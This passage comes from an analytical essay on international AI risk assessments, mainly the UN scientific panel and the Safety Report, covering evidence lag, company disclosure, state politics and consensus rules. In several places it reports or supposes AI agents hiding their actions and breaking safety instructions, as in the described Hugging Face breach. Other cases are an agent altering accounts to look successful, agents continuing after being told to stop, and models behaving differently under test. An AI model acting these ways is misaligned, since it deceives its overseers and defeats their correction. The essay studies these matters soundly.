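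The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and describes three responses: tests that have a system carry out tasks in a changing environment, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release. The panel admits that few organisations have invested enough to build such tests. Examining the inside of a closed model requires access that only its developer can give, and much of the data on how people use a model also belongs to the developer. The panel's optimism therefore depends on somebody paying for the tests and on companies giving access to their models and usage data.

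Evidence can also cover some problems better than others. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that researchers do not choose their subjects at random, so a government that acts only on existing evidence will systematically neglect some problems. This is a difficulty for an assessment, because it reviews existing research. Both AI assessments list gaps in the evidence, which helps, but they can list only gaps that somebody has noticed.

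### What a delay costs

The UN panel says the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of how quickly an assessment goes out of date. Researchers measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months.

| Delay | Growth if length doubles every seven months | Growth if length doubles every four months |
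|---|---|---|
| 2 months, roughly the gap between the 2026 Safety Report's evidence and its publication | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months, a yearly report | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 36 months, a typical biodiversity assessment | 35 times | 512 times |

If a report correctly states that AI can complete a one-hour programming task, a year later the right figure would be between 3.3 and 8 hours. After three years it would be between 35 and 512 hours, or from just under one working week to almost 13. It would be even higher after the climate panel's cycle of five to seven years.

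This calculation illustrates the drawback of a slow cycle and is not a forecast. The trend could slow or stop, and it covers only some kinds of software work. Small differences in the doubling time also compound. The fast estimate is about 2.4 times the slow one after a year and more than 14 times after three years. Tucker and colleagues add that the doubling time is one of the figures that come from developers or people close to them.

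The result also depends on how reliable the system has to be. In October 2025, the Safety Report team wrote that AI could complete tasks of over two hours with a 50% success rate. Four months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The second figure is lower because it is based on a stricter standard, but a minister who compared the two without knowing this could easily conclude that AI had become less capable.

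Some findings stay accurate for longer. For example, the UN panel's finding that AI performs worse in less common languages has held for several years. A fast assessment cycle matters most for findings about what AI can do and whether safeguards still work.

### One benchmark figure, three months on

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the best score on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88%. The panel's chart shows that these scores cover Tiers 1 to 3 and exclude Tier 4, which contains the hardest problems.

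By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, where the best score in July 2025 had been about 5%. It then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

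These scores are not directly comparable, because the tiers differ and Epoch AI had also changed the test. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a correction on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The panel published its 88% almost three weeks later, but its chart ends in the spring, so the score probably comes from the uncorrected problems. The panel could have dealt with this by printing the test version and result date beside each score.

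### The first thematic brief as a test of speed

When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI launched its July report, the United Nations called the panel a scientific body "designed to move with the technology". The first real test of that claim was the panel's thematic brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September 2026. The brief examined the Hugging Face breach and how OpenAI's agents had behaved in tests since May, with no human directing the individual steps.

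Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood, published their findings on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The panel's brief came out 67 days after the disclosure and 26 days after those reports, so most of the 67 days passed before the investigators had published anything. Earlier access to the evidence could have saved more than a month, compared with a couple of weeks at most from faster drafting.

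According to the United Nations, the panel concluded that the immediate lesson was that cybersecurity basics had been neglected and safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

Passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* explain why this is different from an ordinary malfunction. An AI system that gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge usually improves as it becomes more competent, but greater competence can make things worse if the system is pursuing a goal that conflicts with what its user wants. For instance, better arithmetic would help a bookkeeping agent that adds up invoices badly, but an agent that alters the accounts to look successful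 would become better at altering them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It also made no recommendations, though it reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could consider. This restraint seems right, because one incident can show that a kind of failure is possible but not how often it will happen.

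The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's independent investigation and wider research. It did not do its own investigation of the incident, so it could not have written much if the companies had stayed silent.

The brief shows signs of haste. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version", and the panel's web page gives its title in two forms. More importantly, the press release says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a very broad conclusion to draw from a brief built around one incident. The panel had other research on misaligned goals to support that conclusion, but outside reviewers would probably have asked for more careful wording. The panel plans to post updated versions at the same address and list the earlier ones, which should let readers see what it corrects. Governments needed the document quickly, so this is better than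 holding it back for months of review.

The panel also notes in its brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is an argument for wider access to company information. On the day of publication, Secretary-General Guterres encouraged experts "from frontier AI labs and AI safety institutes" to engage further, according to dpa-AFX. They can decline because the panel has no power to demand documents or testimony.

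### Why peer review lags

Peer review often takes many months because authors may have to revise a paper more than once. By the time a journal publishes it, the AI company may have replaced the model that the authors studied.

Pouget and colleagues note that scientific assessments have traditionally relied on peer-reviewed papers and government data, but that governments hold little of the data on advanced AI. An assessment limited to these sources would be well checked but out of date. If its writers accept other sources, they have to do much of the checking themselves, including on material in many languages and formats.

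Peer review would not solve the problem of company evidence, because reviewers can check whether a paper's method makes sense but usually can't rerun a test on a model that its developer keeps private. Almost no university could build a comparable model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if the growth continues, the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027.

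Researchers post preprints before peer review, so other scientists can respond within days. A company can publish a blog post just as quickly, but the post may leave out the details needed to check the result. An assessment should therefore treat a preprint with published data and code differently from a company's announcement, even though neither has been peer reviewed.

### What only companies know

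Developers know what data they used to train a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model performed in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues say developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private, such as protecting trade secrets and making models harder to attack. But secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as using copyrighted material without permission.

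Training data matters for safety because it affects what a model can do. Researchers have shown that removing certain material before training can prevent a model from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge. Without information about a company's training data, an outside scientist can't tell whether the company took this precaution.

Companies also have more capable models in house than those they sell, so even a study of every public model would miss the most advanced systems. This matters for an assessment of emerging risks because a dangerous capability may first appear in a model that no outsider has used.

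Data on how people use AI is just as important. Bengio and colleagues cite platform data showing that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. Only OpenAI could have produced this figure, because only it can analyse conversations across the whole service. The figure does not show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises. Researchers would need to follow users over time to investigate that, which is difficult because they have limited access to real conversations.

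Models that anyone can download are a partial exception, because outside scientists can examine them closely without the developer's permission. However, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that people can also use these models without the developer seeing anything, so nobody has a full record of their use, which makes that use harder to study.

### How accurate results can still mislead

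A developer can publish a test score that is correct but misleading. If the answers were on the internet, the model may have memorised them during training and may do much worse on similar questions that were not in its training data. Models can also use shortcuts to score well on multiple-choice tests, and some can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

A test can also miss a problem entirely. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed similar. A company that published only those scores would have reported accurate results without revealing the increase in errors.

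Companies can also mislead readers through selective disclosure, without falsifying anything. If a company runs ten safety tests and publishes only the seven good results, readers will think the model is safer than it is. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* gives the example of Bing Chat, an AI assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. Users found that it sometimes became deceptive or openly aggressive. According to the paper, Microsoft never published a report on what had happened, so other developers and governments missed a chance to learn from it.

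OpenAI's technical report on the 2026 breach is a clear improvement on that record. But another company had been attacked and had already disclosed the breach, so it would have been difficult for OpenAI to stay silent. A developer is much less certain to publish as much about a failure that stayed inside its own systems.

None of this justifies leaving out company evidence, because an assessment that did so would lose the figure on mental health crises as well as the flattering benchmark scores. A sensible assessment would give more weight to results that outsiders have repeated and to results that go against the company's commercial interest. The Safety Report marks company sources with asterisks, which lets readers apply some of this caution themselves.

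### How a trusted intermediary would work

Pouget and colleagues suggest setting up trusted intermediaries between companies and scientists. A trusted intermediary is an organisation that companies allow to see confidential data on condition that it protects their secrets. The proposal is only a sketch, but in practice it would probably work roughly like this:

1. The intermediary and the companies agree what data to collect, how to define each measure and who may use the results.
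2. Each company submits its data in confidence, such as test results, figures on how people use its models and reports of harm.
3. The intermediary checks the submissions and filters out trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker.
4. It combines the companies' figures and removes their names.
5. It publishes the results, or passes them to the scientists writing an assessment.

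For example, companies could report how often their agents carry on after a user tells them to stop. The intermediary might then publish the rate across all companies and its trend, without saying which company did worst. An assessment could use these figures to show governments whether the problem was getting better or worse.

Anonymity is hard to guarantee when there are so few leading developers. If an intermediary published the combined total for two companies, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. Publishing a range instead of a total would protect them better but give scientists less information. Combining the data can also hide what a government most needs to know, such as whether one model accounts for nearly all the failures.

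Companies would also need a reason to submit bad news. Pouget and colleagues mention legal reporting requirements and "safe harbour" rules, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports honestly. A participant in their 2024 workshop reported meaningful interest from industry. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a company can easily express interest before anyone asks it for data.

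Aviation has a working precedent. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

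In 1976 the US aviation regulator and the space agency NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details, looks for patterns and issues warnings. NASA cannot punish the people who report. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, but not for crimes or accidents. NASA puts the reports it receives into a public database that researchers can search.

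NASA's reporting system shows that people will report their own mistakes to a neutral body if doing so protects them, but most of its reports come from individuals, so it does not show that companies will hand over commercially valuable data. A later American programme is closer to what AI would need. Airlines contribute flight data and safety reports to a system that MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs for the regulator, and they can compare themselves with the whole industry. However, airlines fly similar aircraft and have agreed measures of a dangerous approach or a near miss. AI developers do not yet have equivalent definitions, so an intermediary would first have to create them.

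### What companies disclose now

AI safety institutes have some of the access that an intermediary would need. In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to study major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart tested models from both companies and published the results. But these arrangements are voluntary. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in July 2026 that, although the law requires some disclosures, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It added that without independent assessment to a common standard, confidence in safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

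Since February 2025, the OECD has run a reporting framework based on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies agreed in the Hiroshima AI Process. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers, which makes the companies' policies easier to compare. But most of the questions are about procedures, so a company can explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities without saying what the tests found. An assessment could use the answers to describe what companies say they do, but not to judge whether it works.

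Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce legal requirements such as safety evaluations, published safety plans, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. These requirements are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be.

Even a good law requiring companies to report to their government may not help an international assessment. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) gives the example of a company that reports a new cyber or biological capability to its government, whose national security experts could then propose further tests. Much of that information would probably have to stay secret, so scientists writing for other governments would learn nothing unless someone had the authority to prepare a version they could use.

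## Why do states and scientists disagree about these assessments?

In public, governments have argued much more about who should assess AI, and for what purpose, than about whether particular findings are true. Scientists accept much of the same evidence but disagree about what it implies for more capable systems. The two disputes affect each other because a government that dislikes a warning can point to the experts who doubt it.

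### The vote on the UN panel

The General Assembly created the UN panel without a vote in August 2025, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). AP (2026) reports that American allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

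The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. Their absence is weak evidence of their views, because small delegations miss many votes and countries that fall two years behind on their UN contributions lose their right to vote. Still, the 117 votes came from only about 60% of the membership.

The American representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, so her complaint about regulation makes more sense as a prediction that other governments would use the panel's findings to justify international rules. That prediction is plausible,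 because some governments do want such rules.

Ukraine abstained for a much narrower reason. It supported the panel and joined an EU statement welcoming it the same day, but had "serious reservations" about an expert whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said the expert had links to Russian institutions, including managing a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose one member without opposing the other 39. Paraguay and Tunisia do not appear among the speakers in the UN's account of the meeting, so the United States is the only country in that account to explain an objection in principle.

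### What the United States and China want

Eight days after the vote, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, told an AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI". AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he praised the previous year's American effort to shift the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

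The next day, the Indian government announced that 86 countries, including the United States and China, had endorsed a declaration on cooperation over AI. The National's *New global AI declaration 86 countries including UAE back framework in India* (2026) reports that the text covers secure and trusted AI, among other subjects, and stresses respect for national sovereignty. The United States will evidently sign a shared statement if it gives no international body authority. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that in June a State Department official saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", although the administration still opposed global standards that Russia and China could shape.

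The United States also has less to gain than other countries from a shared scientific account because it has better access to the evidence. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May the US government's AI testing centre made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June, President Trump set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. A UN report based on published sources would add little to what American officials can learn this way, though it could give foreign governments arguments for restricting American companies.

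China supports the panel and wants it to treat capacity-building (helping countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue". At a General Assembly briefing on 19 June, its representative said the world does not want an "AI Iron curtain" and called for developers to share knowledge and open-source technology. China has an obvious interest in this, because Chinese companies publish some of the most widely used downloadable models and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary from a centre at China's Fudan University, welcomed the panel's recognition of Chinese open models and suggested export controls as a subject for early study. The commentary is not an official statement, but it fits the government's position.

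A shared account could also embarrass China. If the panel found strong evidence that people misuse downloadable models more often than models a company controls, other governments might want limits on the technology China is promoting. Fudan University's commentary itself says open models need stronger safeguards.

China is also working outside the UN. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which would probably be based in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues describe it as part of an alternative structure for governing AI. China can therefore praise the UN panel's neutrality while building an organisation in which it would have more influence.

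### What the EU, Britain and the developing countries want

The European Union wants facts it can defend. "The political debate on AI is currently outpacing the empirical one", its representative said in Geneva in July (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). He complained that governments were basing decisions on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. The EU already has binding rules on AI, so it would benefit if an independent body confirmed that the risks they address are real. It would lose if the evidence showed that the rules did not work, or if people came to see the panel as biased.

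The EU showed its concern about bias at the June briefing by asking how the panel handles members' ties to technology companies and how it would present scientific disagreements. It also asked for rapid advice between annual reports and suggested at least nine subjects for thematic briefs. These requests are hard to reconcile with its insistence in Geneva on "peer-reviewed" evidence, because peer review can take longer than the gap between two reports. The EU will probably have to accept some evidence that has not been peer-reviewed.

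Britain has concentrated on method. In February, it urged the panel's members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. In June, it asked whether the methodology would be public and how the panel would avoid duplicating the Safety Report. Ressa replied that the Safety Report had been an important source for the panel. Britain provides the Safety Report's secretariat, so it has something to lose if the UN panel takes over the same subject.

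An assessment can give the Group of 77 (G77), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, information that most of its members cannot produce themselves. Uganda's representative said developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems. Morocco's representative pointed out that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies creating it. Both countries also want the panel to say how AI could help them develop. If its reports described only dangers, wealthy countries might use them to justify limits on technology that poorer countries have barely begun to use.

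The G77 asked the panel for "concrete and actionable recommendations" on matters such as financing, technology transfer and access to data. China and India both aligned themselves with the G77's statement. China also wanted practical recommendations, but India told the panel to avoid "policy prescription", stick to its mandate and pay equal attention to opportunities and risks. Britain supported help with scientific expertise and evaluation methods "rather than infrastructure alone", whereas many developing countries made computing power a high priority.

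Bengio told the G77 that the panel makes no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it. He was right about the mandate, but a panel that ignored governments completely could produce excellent reports that nobody used. Oweke, who used to negotiate for the G77, argues that governments regard a scientific body as legitimate when it responds to their priorities, while scientists find it credible when it can publish unwelcome evidence. The panel's members could partly meet the G77's request by assessing which training schemes, data-sharing arrangements or public computing centres have worked elsewhere. That would help ministers choose between them without recommending one.

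Countries' positions on risk do not divide neatly by wealth, or between the West and its rivals. France encouraged the panel not to be afraid of sounding the alarm, while South Korea wanted governance to be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven". Russia, which insisted on political neutrality and on keeping military AI out of the report, asked what could ensure human oversight as AI systems begin to help create their successors. Bengio said scientists do not yet know how to make sure such systems follow instructions.

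### What governments did with the report in Geneva

The panel presented its preliminary report on 6 July, the first day of the Global Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. That was 46 more countries than had voted for the panel. The United States had described the Dialogue as an overreach in February, but it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty.

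Governments did not adopt the report's findings or reject them. The outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who identified four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them:

- AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as gaining access
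- investment and cooperation to close the gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills
- human rights, and especially the protection of children
- international cooperation, with the UN as a place for all countries to meet

The first three reflect parts of the panel's report. None of the four is about people losing control of AI systems, or about the panel's main warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that participants did acknowledge the growing gap between capabilities and methods for managing risk. The co-chairs may have left this gap out of their list because governments agreed on the problem but not on a response, or because other subjects took up more of the meeting.

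The consultations before the Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, had already shown a difference in priorities. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups, including companies, academics and civil society, put safety first. The consultations took place before the panel published anything, so the ranking does not show that governments ignored its warnings. The two priorities also overlap, because a country without engineers who can test an AI system cannot do much about its safety.

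Estonia's co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, credited the panel with giving the discussion a shared baseline of evidence, according to Global Network Initiative. He had helped run the meeting, so he had reason to be positive. Participants in a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised were more divided. Some thought the report had helped extend the UN's attention from capacity-building to safety and security, and more than one saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the debate abstract and the next steps unclear. They also noticed that the panel has a three-year mandate, while the Dialogue is mandated for only one more session. After May 2027 the panel could still be writing reports with no dedicated meeting of governments to discuss them.

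The UN's leadership was less restrained than its scientists. When the report came out on 1 July, Secretary-General Guterres told governments "do not wait" and called for shared rules, as UN News' *'The science is here'* reports. He is entitled to draw political conclusions, and the panel is not responsible for them. But a government that already suspects the panel's work is meant to lead to regulation will probably pay little attention to the difference between his conclusions and the panel's.

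### The declaration by 22 countries

On 21 September, during the General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders in New York, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led the effort. According to dpa-AFX, Guterres drew attention to the declaration's call for states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. The institution would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI systems cross "capability thresholds", meaning agreed levels of dangerous ability.

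The panel published its brief on loss of control the same day as the declaration. The two documents address the same fear, but the brief cannot have persuaded the 22 governments, which must have negotiated their declaration earlier. The declaration goes much further than the panel's mandate and calls for the kind of standard-setting body that the United States rejects.

Support for such an institution is hard to judge. Twenty-two countries signed the declaration, about a ninth of the UN's membership and fewer than a fifth of the number that voted for the panel. But a few leaders organised the declaration on the margins of a UN meeting, and it was not put to a vote, so a country that did not sign does not necessarily oppose the institution. The wording is also cautious, since a government can explore creating an institution without ever agreeing to one.

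### What scientists know and what they extrapolate

At the press event in New York on 21 September, Barral and Ressa criticised apocalyptic talk about AI. According to The Straits Times, the question was mainly about Jacob Coxon, a former employee of Anthropic and OpenAI, who had said that people building AI thought it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. An engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July thought it might already be too late to prevent this. Bengio said it was important to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree.

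On the same day, these scientists' own panel warned that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A scientist can consistently hold both positions. An engineer can say that nobody has shown a bridge to be safe, and that its supports are cracking, without predicting that it will fall this year. The panel's warning was about safeguards that developers are using now, while the former employees were talking about the worst possible outcome and, in Coxon's case, a date for it.

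Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long expected to lead to loss of control: an AI system with a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. It is established that all three were present in the breach of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. It is reasonable to infer, with support from other research, that current training methods can produce the same kind of behaviour elsewhere. The claim that the problem will get worse in more capable systems is an extrapolation, and the claim that people would then fail to stop those systems before a catastrophe is a more distant one.

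Experts who accept the same facts can reach very different estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe because their disagreements multiply at each step. In a hypothetical example, one expert thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will keep advancing rapidly, a 50% chance that developers will then fail to fix misaligned goals, and a 25% chance that this failure will lead to a catastrophe. The combined probability is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10%. Another expert puts the same three chances at 40%, 10% and 5%, which gives 0.2%, one-fiftieth of the first estimate.

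More evidence would help with some of these steps more than others. Researchers can test whether a new training method reduces misaligned behaviour, and they can find out within months whether a trend in capabilities has continued, but they cannot run an experiment on whether society would recover from losing control of a very capable system. Bengio told the General Assembly that progress could stop or continue at its current rate, that nobody can predict which will happen, and that countries should prepare for all of these scenarios. He considers the failure to take the range of scenarios seriously a collective blind spot.

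Even an unlikely risk can deserve attention because, as Bengio pointed out in June, risk management also takes account of what is at stake. In the invented figures above, even the more optimistic expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 500, which few governments would accept from a new type of power station. So the two experts might well agree on testing agents more strictly before release, even though they disagree about whether the danger justifies stopping development altogether.

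The criticism of apocalyptic language is partly about tactics. Bengio objected to "shouting very loudly" because somebody else can shout just as loudly. That is a sensible warning about public debate, but it doesn't show that the people shouting are wrong. Coxon's claim was about what "could" happen, and the panel has not ruled it out. In July, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase.

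The panel's co-chairs have not always followed their own advice. At the launch of the July report, Ressa said the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high", and she told the General Assembly in June that the world was in an "information Armageddon". She also urged governments to have the courage to act. She is a journalist whose government tried to jail her, and she made clear she was speaking partly as a victim of online attacks. But whether a risk is "too high" depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, which scientists cannot establish. Statements like these make it harder for the panel to present itself as neutral, even if its written findings are careful.

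### What a consensus rule does to contested findings

Ressa told governments in June that they should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because when 40 scientists must agree, they "build toward the center". She repeated in July that the panel had included only findings on which it had broad scientific consensus, according to The National.

The panel can issue a report without unanimous agreement. At a meeting in Madrid in April, members discussed what would happen if one of them disagreed strongly enough to hold up the report. They decided that each member would review the final draft and either sign off on it or have their disagreement stated at the end. According to Bengio, nobody could veto the majority's view, and nobody used the right to dissent. That right protects minority views better than the published report shows, and it resembles the right that government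 nominees have in the Safety Report.

Even so, a rule like this affects a text long before anyone has to sign it. Suppose the panel considers three statements. All 40 members accept that AI agents have violated safety instructions in tests, 30 accept that this will become more common as agents improve, and 12 accept that there is at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2035. The report includes the first statement unchanged, adds a word like "may" to the second, and omits the third. Readers see two statements in much the same tone and cannot tell that almost a third of the panel was considerably more worried.

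The final right of dissent doesn't solve this problem. A scientist who has won a few changes to a paragraph is unlikely to reject a whole report because of what it leaves out. Ressa said members can record that they cannot support a wording and that "dissent stays visible". The published report records no dissent, so she may have meant that it stays visible to the other members.

Requiring consensus removes contested claims of every kind, not just alarming ones. A panel of 40 people from many disciplines presumably includes optimists and sceptics, who may have lost arguments over sentences about medical benefits or the limits of current AI. Ressa's description of the report as a floor is therefore true only if the findings that failed to win agreement were mostly alarming.

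The rule does have an important advantage, because a government cannot easily dismiss a sentence as a rival's propaganda when scientists from the United States, China, Russia and dozens of other countries have endorsed it. Governments could much more easily pick the opinions that suited them from a list of 40 separate ones. Ressa said that national differences had not been the hardest part, and that members found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines on most issues.

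The alternative is to report the spread of expert views. Before any discussion, each expert would privately answer the same precisely worded question, such as how likely it is that by 2030 an AI agent will cause more than a billion dollars of damage against its developer's wishes. The assessment would publish the middle answer, the range and the main reasons on each side. Repeating the question every year would show whether experts were becoming more worried or less. Anonymous answers would also protect members who work for a government or an AI company and might hesitate to disagree with their employer in public.

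A spread of members' estimates can also mislead, because the UN chose its panel for a balance of regions and disciplines, not as a representative sample of AI researchers. A member who specialises in agriculture or children's rights may have no particular insight into loss of control. A larger survey of relevant specialists would be more informative, and the Safety Report has already used expert forecasts in this way. Readers may also treat a collection of guesses as a measurement.

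Consensus works well for statements about what has already happened, such as how AI agents behaved in a test, because most disagreements there are about evidence that the members can examine together. For forecasts, it is more honest to publish the range of members' estimates, since more drafting will not produce agreement about an unknown future. The EU and Britain both asked in June how the panel would handle disagreement. Publishing a range for a few important forecasts would be a more useful answer than another assurance that the members had listened to each other.

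### Does agreement on facts lead to agreement on policy?

One could object that the effort to agree on the facts is beside the point, because governments mostly disagree about what they want. The panel's figure for the American share of AI supercomputing power is an example. An American official may see it as a lead worth protecting. Russia complained in June that a few states hold the infrastructure and expertise, and the G77 wants wealthy countries to share technology. None of them needs to dispute the figure, and a more accurate one would not bring them closer to agreement.

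The same is true of safety. The United States has chosen a voluntary scheme for advanced models and the EU has binding rules, though both have access to much the same published research. Even the EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, more because of the burden on its companies than because it had found the systems to be safe.

This objection is right that an assessment cannot settle conflicts of interest, but it is less convincing as a reason not to have one. Without an agreed account of the evidence, a government that finds a rule inconvenient can claim to doubt the evidence, and other governments have to spend their time arguing about that. Once they share an account, that government has to explain why it accepts the risk. Negotiators can then argue about their conflicting interests, though they may still fail to agree.

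Governments also don't need to share values to cooperate on a narrow problem. China and the United States can both want warning of an AI agent that is breaking into hospital computers, whatever they think about chip exports. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw international meetings converging on a common set of risks, including cyberattacks, biosecurity, labour market disruption and deepfake harassment. They partly credited the UN panel's report and the Safety Report. This agreement is modest, and it is difficult to know whether the reports caused it.

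The best reply to the objection is that some policies cannot work without agreed facts. The 22 countries want governments to meet when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Somebody has to define those thresholds and judge whether a system has crossed one, and rival governments have to accept that judgment. Even the more limited American idea of coordinating on real-world harms requires countries to agree on which harms have occurred and whether AI caused them.

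## Should there be one report or two?

Governments already have two reports and can keep both, merge them or connect them. The main argument for two reports comes from an August 2024 proposal, made a year before the UN created its panel. The UN then chose a design that the proposal had warned against. Two reports still look better than one, but more for depth and insurance than for speed, which was one of the original reasons.

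### The two-report proposal

The proposal came out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The paper by Pouget and colleagues has 24 authors, who do not necessarily agree with every point in it. One of them, Kwan Yee Ng, had also helped to write the interim Safety Report, so the group had some experience of the process it wanted to continue, and perhaps some attachment to it.

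The argument starts from an ideal: a rigorous assessment, at least once a year, that covers every important issue, uses current data, reflects views from around the world and wins governments' acceptance without telling them what to do. Pouget and colleagues then point out that these aims conflict:

- Involving more governments makes a report more widely acceptable but slows it down.
- Covering more subjects interests more countries but can make the report less coherent.
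- Relying on peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous but leaves out the newest company data.
- Letting officials help with the drafting makes them more likely to accept the findings but gives political interests a way in.

They conclude that "no single institution or process" can lead the world towards scientific agreement on AI's risks. A single report would have to compromise on every aim, whereas two could each concentrate on what they do best. From this they draw three recommendations:

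1. The UN should produce a broad report over several years, with scientists and governments writing it together, much as the climate panel does.
2. A separate body should report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would have editorial control, and governments might do no more than endorse the questions.
3. The two bodies should coordinate, but not so closely that one can hold up or weaken the other.

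The step from "no single process" to "no single institution" is the weakest part of the argument. A national statistics office can publish quick monthly estimates and a slower, more thorough annual count. The UN could similarly produce a fast scientific report alongside a slow political one.

Pouget and colleagues gave three reasons against having the UN produce both the scientific and the political report. The UN would have to spread its resources over more subjects, it had no secretariat with the technical knowledge of Britain's AI Safety Institute, and the political report could compromise the scientific one. More money and better recruitment could solve the first two problems. The third is harder to fix, because the same UN leadership would have to protect the scientists from governments while negotiating with those governments over the political report.

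Pouget and colleagues conceded that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable. They wrote this after discussing whether the UN could run an independent report, as its radiation committee, UNSCEAR, does. Their second choice therefore seems fairly close to what the UN went on to create.

### How the proposal compares with events

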